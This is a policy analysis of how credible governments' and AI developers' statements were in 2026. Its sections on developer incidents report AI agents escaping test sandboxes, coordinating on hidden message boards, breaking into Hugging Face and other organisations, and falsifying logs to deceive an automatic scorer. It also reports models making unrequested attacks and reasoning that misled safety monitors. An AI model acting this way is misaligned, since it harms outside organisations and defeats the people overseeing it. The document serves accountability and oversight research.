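The American message was much the same in November. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. In the same speech he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

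When a government's statements conflict, a receiver has reason to look at which of them the government has made sacrifices for. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, which closed a route by which Chinese organisations could rent computing power abroad. American suppliers lose some business under the restriction, while the incident channel and the accord have so far required almost no sacrifice from the government. Beijing could reasonably conclude that the United States is more committed to keeping its lead than to cooperating on safety, although a government can sincerely want both.

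Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. If so, his willingness to talk might shrink along with the lead. Trump also gave Xi a personal assurance that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but he has only two years left in office.

### What China says it wants

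Chinese official statements on AI have been more consistent than American ones. In Shenzhen, Xi called for China and the United States to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Earlier, in September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China would keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). When reporters asked in November about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries, another spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that AI belongs to all humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive groups, according to Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子*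 (2026).

None of these statements offers to slow AI development. Guo spoke in May of promoting AI's development and improving its governance together. "Human control" is broad enough to cover almost any policy, so China could keep its word while developing AI as fast as it can.

China gives up little by taking these positions, and some of them would benefit it. A country that thinks it is behind gains if international rules restrain the country ahead, and China would have more influence in the United Nations than in a group chosen by Washington. Xi may be sincere, but an insincere leader in his position would probably say the same things. Chinese officials' visits to developers to discuss limits on releasing advanced models are better evidence of concern, because such limits would slow China's own companies. Adopting the limits and letting outsiders see that its developers had obeyed would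 be stronger evidence, because a government interested only in restraining the Americans would not want to make that sacrifice.

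## What AI developers said and did during the incidents of 2026

AI developers had real incidents to explain in 2026, so outsiders can compare what they said with what they did.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it offers to the public, and the other was an internal research model that OpenAI says it never meant to release. Both ran as agents, without some of their usual safeguards, in a test environment that should have kept them off the internet. Some agents reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

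After OpenAI announced this, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its Claude models had broken into three organisations from a partner's test environment that Anthropic and the partner had wrongly believed was offline.

### How long the developers took

The table gives the dates for these incidents and four others.

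| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Told those affected | Public learned of the developer's role | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing the culprit |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | June | August | 10 September | September | Announcement by the Australian government |
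| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic's own search, after OpenAI's announcement |
| Anthropic: fourth incident | January | August | Unknown | September | Anthropic's own search |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August | Unknown |
| Google | May | Unknown | Unknown | September | A press report, which Google then confirmed |

According to the dates in its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI took seven to nine days to connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in, but then told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day. Anthropic took 85 to 114 days to find the earliest of its three incidents, three more days to notify the organisations and another three to tell the public. In the Australian case, OpenAI took one to three months to find the break-in and then 10 to 40 days to tell the government. Google confirmed the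 event three to five months after it happened.

In the cases where the dates are known, most of the delay came before the developer noticed anything. A law requiring developers to report an incident within three days of discovering it would have changed little in the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases, but it would have made the Australian warning come at least a week earlier.

Anthropic's July disclosure is the best evidence of candour in the table. The two organisations it first managed to reach had not detected the intrusions, so Anthropic could probably have stayed silent without anyone finding out. OpenAI had less choice about disclosing the Hugging Face breach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement and that its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server, so even a developer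 that preferred secrecy would have had good reason to own up. OpenAI doesn't seem to have suspected itself until late, since it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

These six entries are a small part of the total. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 28 July, OpenAI had said it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face intrusion. That may still be true, but a reader in July could easily have concluded that little else had happened.

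Outside testers can also disclose incidents. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests in which the institute had deliberately given it access. The institute found no resulting harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

### What OpenAI had noticed before July

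OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, but some of its staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. The technical report gives this sequence:

- In May, agents in training began leaving one another messages on an internal server, although they were meant to work alone. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent doing this and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
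- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were using such a message board. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the server had failed, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and made repairs, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents set up a new message board and reached the internet again. Three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

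OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. If an executive had denied in early July knowing of any escaping agents, the denial might have been sincere, even though a team in the same company had watched agents escape in May. A government that relies on such a denial needs to ask whom the executive consulted before making it.

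Outside investigators didn't examine the events of May, so this description of them relies on OpenAI's own account. That account is fairly believable because it makes OpenAI look careless, and the company had little reason to invent it, but it could still leave out something worse.

OpenAI also kept a small promise by publishing the report. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more detail and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without saying when. The report appeared 36 days after the first announcement. Anyone could see whether OpenAI had published it, so breaking the promise would have hurt its reputation.

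### What outsiders confirmed and corrected

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days on OpenAI's premises. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis.

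They confirmed that OpenAI had named the right models. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. To check whether OpenAI had given them a fair sample of transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that their roughly 1,300 transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant message-board activity, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have hidden many of the participants.

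In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to "a combination of OpenAI models" and didn't mention that the agents had worked together. In their investigation, Wijk and colleagues later counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents handed out tasks, and others risked failing their own tests to gather information for the group. OpenAI may not have known this on 21 July, and it described the agents' message boards at a security conference before the outside report appeared.

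Wijk and colleagues corrected OpenAI's announcement most clearly on the agents' motive. OpenAI had said the agents wanted the solutions to the hacking test, but Wijk and colleagues found that they already had a way to produce the secret codes that counted as answers. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they thought it would reject a code obtained by cheating. They were wrong about the scorer, so the attack gained them nothing.

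OpenAI accepted this only in part in its two documents of 26 August. The technical report still describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. The shorter summary also says that beliefs about the scorer kept many agents attacking after they had the right code. The difference matters because an agent that studies the scorer is looking for a way to deceive whoever checks its work, while one that steals an answer is cheating on a test.

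Some agents went further and experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they saw were small, obvious and aimed at the automatic scorer rather than at people, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. If a developer handed over its agents' logs to show that an intrusion was an accident, a foreign government would have to worry that the agents, and not only the developer, might have altered them.

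### What the investigators could not see

OpenAI chose the period for the investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any confidential information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues say the text notes every removal that was important to their conclusions. One note marks the removal of details about how OpenAI had trained and used the internal research model. Readers would need these details to judge whether the next model is likely to do the same.

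The agreement listed seven questions. OpenAI proposed one of them, which asked whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The answer was yes, because an estimated 30% to 40% of its tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. The agreement excluded several questions that would have been more awkward for the company:

- whether similar incidents had happened before
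- how the behaviour arose in training
- whether the safeguards and planned repairs were any good
- how well OpenAI had investigated itself

METR had earlier said that a full investigation should trace the causes in training and could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

The investigators also couldn't run the internal research model, because OpenAI had closed off access to it. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and say they can't rule out that it misled them on purpose. A government that needed an answer within hours would have to rely even more on such models.

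### Anthropic's first account and its second

In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It said that Claude had been told it was offline and had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It added that its newest model had stopped when it realised a target was real, and listed several differences between its incidents and OpenAI's.

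Anthropic withdrew much of this in a longer assessment in September. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly stated that its environment was simulated, despite having strong evidence to the contrary. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The newest model's decision to stop "may have been a lucky outcome", because it continued the attack in most reruns. Anthropic said it should not have used Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

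The first search had also missed some transcripts, which contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for METR's prospective review, so the review had already been useful. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and reported no further case as serious.

Anthropic published six days after finding the first three incidents and partly blames the mistakes on this haste. Publishing quickly will sometimes lead to errors, but waiting for certainty leaves victims uninformed. All of Anthropic's July errors made the company look better, so readers have reason to trust the dates and damage in an early report more than its explanation of the cause. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach sensibly suggests that companies date their corrections so that readers can see what was known at each point.

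METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. Its agreement with Anthropic is broader than the one with OpenAI, because it covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information.

### What the developers paused

Both companies also stopped some of their work. Much of it was reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

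| Pause | What stopped | What continued | When work resumed | Could outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July intrusion | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | Smaller-scale training and tests while the largest run was on hold | Largest run on 28 August, with some small runs still on hold on 1 September | No published outside check |
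| OpenAI, from 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | Exercises in which AI agents attacked OpenAI's defences | 1 October | METR and Redwood had not verified later security fixes |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The planned October release | Unknown | Unknown | The missing release is visible, the reason is not |
| Anthropic, hacking tests | Outside tests of unreleased models for several weeks, and internal ones briefly | Other kinds of test | By 31 August | Outside testers would have noticed |
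| Anthropic, training | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models, for several weeks | Lower-risk environments | Mostly by 31 August, with some still paused | No published outside check |

Neither company gave a figure for the cost of its pauses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to great cost and delays to research, but gives only one figure, an estimate that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. This is an instalment cost that OpenAI can stop incurring at any time.

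The pauses were sunk costs. The first halts in July reveal little about how careful OpenAI is, because agents had gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters, and even a company with no interest in safety would stop work to clean up its network. OpenAI's decision to hold back its largest run until 28 August is more informative to outsiders, because other training had already resumed by then and the company was waiting for stronger protections and more evidence that its models would behave.

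The August announcement also committed OpenAI to very little. OpenAI described a two-week pause that had already happened and said the largest run would wait until the company had enough evidence to proceed, but OpenAI itself would decide what evidence was enough. Ten days later it decided that it had enough, and outsiders could not tell whether it had met its standard or lowered it.

Rivals could learn even less from the September pause, which began after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that work resumed on 1 October, but the company did not announce this until 23 October. Conditional promises to pause need faster disclosure, because a developer that stopped training in September because OpenAI had could have kept waiting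 for three weeks after OpenAI resumed.

During the pause, OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws that would have let them escape, and the company says it repaired these before resuming. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported several more weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

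The shelved release is the easiest of these decisions to observe. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Customers can confirm that the model isn't for sale, but not whether OpenAI still uses it internally, which is where the July incident began. OpenAI gave up revenue from the release, but a model that doesn't reliably follow instructions might have sold badly, so the decision may have cost less than it seems.

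Anthropic announced its pauses on 31 August, when they were mostly over, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Axios reported them as new in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic's post also disclosed two earlier measures. In February, the company had discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In April, it had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults. These decisions may have made Anthropic's models safer, but they couldn't reassure rivals or regulators who didn't know about them.

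Unlike the other pauses, Anthropic's halt to outside hacking tests required people at other organisations to stop working, and they could contradict the company if it lied. Before restarting, they had to accept new rules, including a check that the test environment was sealed. However, a halt to safety tests does little to reassure a rival if training continues, since the developer could produce a stronger model that fewer outsiders have examined.

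### Astra as an admission and an advertisement

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) called Astra the first model at that level. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

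OpenAI's evidence included Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that some of these flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so it made a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests led by experts, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

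This admission seems to have put OpenAI at a disadvantage. OpenAI's policy requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model both during development and before release. The company limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers and warned ordinary customers that safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. The admission also gave regulators a reason to take an interest.

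But the admission was also good publicity. OpenAI was promoting to customers the same ability that was being described to regulators as a danger. Two days after the admission, OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed the perfect ExploitBench score among the reasons to want "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". A week after that, OpenAI was telling businesses that Astra was state of the art in cybersecurity. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence.

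Both readings can be right, and the commercial motive doesn't make the claim about capability false. A developer whose model was weaker than advertised would have restricted its product without any benefit, and the testers it admitted would soon have been disappointed. The designation is therefore good evidence that Astra is a capable hacker. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI is cautious, because the company began releasing Astra two days later, and a developer that cared mainly about sales could have accepted the same restrictions in exchange for an impressive label.

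OpenAI's claims about Astra's restraint are harder to accept. In a test inspired by the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets 56% of the time without its normal safeguards, and Astra never did. But on 28 September the UK AI Security Institute reported the opposite pattern, according to The Next Web. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

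The two tests used different scenarios, and the institute counted completed attacks. Astra's higher score may partly reflect greater skill, since a weaker model could try just as often and fail. Even so, Astra misbehaved in more than a quarter of the institute's runs, though it never did so in its developer's test. A foreign government judging whether Astra might enter its networks without permission would be unwise to rely on the developer's result.

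OpenAI also says that Astra took no part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI adds in its technical report that a different model from the same family regained administrator access to OpenAI's systems on 19 July. That model's later training stages, which shape much of a model's behaviour, differed from Astra's, so comparing the two may be unfair to Astra. But someone who read only the statement about Hugging Face would not learn what the other model did.

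To check models after release, OpenAI relies partly on monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. According to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), Astra seems to do less of its thinking in writing, which gives researchers less to inspect. When Anthropic ran new monitors of this kind on its own incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated. A developer can therefore sincerely report that its monitors found nothing wrong when misleading reasoning has caused them to miss a problem.

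## Whether AI developers keep their public promises

Developers also make promises in calmer times. In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence of what 16 companies had done to fulfil them by the end of 2024. Fifteen had signed in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

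Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. The promise to red-team models, or attack them to find weaknesses, became three indicators: whether the company did it internally, whether it used outsiders, and whether the tests covered all the listed risks. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

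The average company scored 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple did worst with 13%. Scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images so that people can trace them | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Prioritise research on risks to society | 55% |
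| Share safety information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-team models | 35% |
| Help to address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model. (The paper gives two averages for protecting them because it scores the company Palantir at zero in one place and 100% in another.)

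The top score is inflated because half of the companies made no audio or image models and received credit for a promise they had no chance to break. Without that commitment, the overall average would be about 47%.

Companies did best where keeping the promise also helped sell the product. All 16 reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market incentives. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. A company would probably advertise its model's abilities even without a promise, so high scores don't show that the commitments changed what companies did.

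### What a missing point means

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public document showing that the company met the indicator. A company that protects its model weights well but keeps its methods secret gets the same score as one that doesn't protect them. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could say nothing about the other seven without breaking its word. Companies also have a good reason to keep some security measures secret.

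The method can also give credit to a company that breaks a promise. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published about themselves, not leaks or press reports, and gave points for helpful steps even if the company also did something contradictory. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores therefore measure how well companies document their good behaviour rather than what share of their promises they keep.

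Asking companies directly can uncover things they haven't published. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the American and British government institutes and three private organisations that had tested its models. But a company can leave awkward facts out of such a survey. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* requires more detail. It gave OpenAI zero for explaining how it acquires training data, even though OpenAI had listed broad sources such as the public internet. Both documents measure what OpenAI disclosed, not whether it kept its promises.

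At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, promised to set risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds and usually holds most of the evidence about whether a model has crossed one.

To review an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) received unpublished documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which relied heavily on unpublished tests, monitoring and a survey of how models were used inside the company. METR assessed whether the evidence supported the report's main claims, but not whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Reviewers with this kind of access can find weak arguments that a count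 of public documents would miss. They are less likely to notice when a developer withholds the most damaging material, because the developer chooses much of what they see.

### A pause that Anthropic could cancel

In 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the protections it would need as its models became more dangerous. The company promised to pause training of more powerful models if its progress outran its ability to follow the required safety procedures. The promise didn't depend on what other developers were doing.

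Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, the company relied more on publishing safety plans and risk reports.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. This is a serious argument, and it is why many promises to pause need an exit clause. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it already had rivals. The AI policy publication Transformer headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses*. Chris Painter of METR told Time that moving away from fixed thresholds could let danger build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off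 an alarm.

The new condition is also an exit clause that only Anthropic can judge, because outsiders don't know who is ahead or by how much.

A promise that a developer can amend is mainly a statement of its present intentions. It constrains the developer only to the extent that amending it would be damaging, and the criticism in February wasn't damaging enough to deter Anthropic. The company did make the change openly, so governments and rivals knew that they could no longer rely on the old promise. Anthropic could still stop training without the rule. That summer, it voluntarily paused some of its riskier training after its models had broken into other organisations.

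### A limit that Anthropic paid to keep

In the same week, Anthropic kept a different promise, and the US government publicly penalised it for doing so. The company's contract with the Department of Defense, worth up to $200 million, ruled out using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic permit any lawful use by 27 February. Amodei refused on 26 February. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally associated with foreign adversaries.

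Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction against the government's measures, calling them unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another law, which left Anthropic shut out of defence contracts while that case continued. By 29 September relations had improved enough for Amodei to join other executives at a White House meeting on AI, though that didn't resolve the dispute over military use.

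Anthropic's refusal fits the definition of a costly signal better than most corporate promises do. The government had threatened a specific penalty, so a company that had adopted the limits only for publicity would have had a strong reason to give way before the deadline. Anthropic's finance chief told the court that the measures could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. That estimate is probably too high, because a company asking for an injunction has to show harm. Anthropic also gained customers from the dispute, though Amodei couldn't have been sure it would when he refused. The day after the deadline, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

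The loss makes these two limits more credible, but it doesn't show that Anthropic will keep its promises in general. Refusing Hegseth mainly put government business at risk, along with some sales to military contractors, whereas an indefinite pause in training would have threatened the whole company. Anthropic may also keep one limit longer than the other. Amodei opposed mass surveillance on principle, but his main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that current models weren't reliable enough, so Anthropic could drop that limit once it judged models to be reliable enough.

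### Promises to slow down

In the summer of 2026, employees of AI developers called for slower progress in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Employees can't commit their employers to anything, but some can send a costly signal. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September with a public warning about AI, before his shares in the company had vested.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed three steps: evaluators embedded in developers, coordination between developers on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. The first was the only step Anthropic committed to take without waiting for others. The proposed slowdown depended on rivals and governments agreeing to it.

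Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right" without committing xAI to anything. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down. None of the four promised to slow down on his own, so continuing at full speed would not by itself break a promise.

Anthropic was moving faster than before. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty is wide, from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. So Amodei's call for a slowdown had thus far required little sacrifice from Anthropic. He may still have been sincere, because a developer that wants everyone to slow down may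 race until they do.

The two kinds of promise could still support each other. Evaluators working inside rival developers could confirm that a slowdown was real if they could see how fast each company was training new models.

### Whether the evaluators are in place

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, within about a month of Amodei's pledge. This was an awkward choice. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

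METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced by mid-October, comes much closer to the pledge. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't block what METR publishes, and can ask for removals only in narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it access and free use of their models.

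OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, just over nine weeks after Altman's pledge. The table compares these assessors with METR's team at Anthropic. Its details come from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which collected them from the announcements.

| Assessor | Time and people | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Models, safety practices and risk management | Some removals from published reports |
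| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Only pre-approved staff can speak freely with the team |
| METR at OpenAI | Unspecified | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | No publication of results on internal-only models |
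| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unspecified | Models' inner workings during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors are serious organisations and may well find problems that OpenAI has missed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will work on site and examine how well OpenAI's tests capture deception and manipulation. But OpenAI has not given the assessors the same access as employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't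 look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on too much of the assessment for it to be independent.

OpenAI replied to NPR that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. This is reasonable for a first attempt, but it falls short of what Altman promised.

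Staff may be reluctant to speak freely. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Either way, a colleague who heard about the dismissals would probably hesitate to tell an assessor something unwelcome.

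thezvi identifies a more basic gap, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could therefore discover that a model misbehaves without learning whether the company had broken a promise in building it.

Altman's pledge of "employee-level access" was at least specific enough for people to see that it wasn't met. The phrase has a fairly clear meaning, and OpenAI and its assessors published their terms, so critics could point out the shortfall within a day. They couldn't have done this with a general promise to take safety seriously.

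### How much an audit can establish

An evaluator's approval means little unless outsiders know how much the evaluator was allowed to check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make this clear. At the first, which the paper calls the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At the second, they see more non-public information, take less on trust and examine risks across the whole company. At the third, they take still fewer assumptions for granted. At the fourth, they can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important.

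Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. METR's access at Anthropic looks closer to the second level because it covers the company's practices as well as its models. OpenAI's four pilots mostly resemble the first level.

Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels aren't yet feasible, which matters most in a crisis between governments. A business customer may be satisfied if an auditor finds no sign of deception, but a Chinese official who suspects an American developer of helping its government prepare a cyberattack would want deception ruled out, which no audit can currently do.

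Audits also go out of date, because a developer can change a model or its safeguards soon after the auditors finish. Brundage and colleagues warn that some conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Once a four-month pilot ends, its findings can't lapse this way unless someone keeps checking whether the conditions still hold.

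METR's study of Anthropic shows both the value and the limits of deep access. Based on her reading of the study and Anthropic's scaling policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company seemed to have already crossed the policy's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of research. An outsider can therefore hold the company to its own definition, though the company decides how to respond. However, Anthropic kept some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk out of the published version, including the analysis of what might slow progress. Readers know this material exists but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

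### When a false statement breaks the law

A law can supply the penalty that a voluntary promise lacks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The law still allows a developer to replace its promises with weaker ones, as Anthropic did in February, if it publishes the change and its reasons.

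A million dollars is a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions, but a lawsuit under older and broader laws could cost more. On 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California sued it over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but did not follow its own policies. The complaint relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from these practices, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

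These are allegations, and OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found. It also says it has published detailed reports and engaged constructively with the attorney general. According to the complaint, however, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, which described only some of the incidents and only in general terms. If the case goes forward, the court could order OpenAI to hand over records that voluntary assessors have no right to demand.

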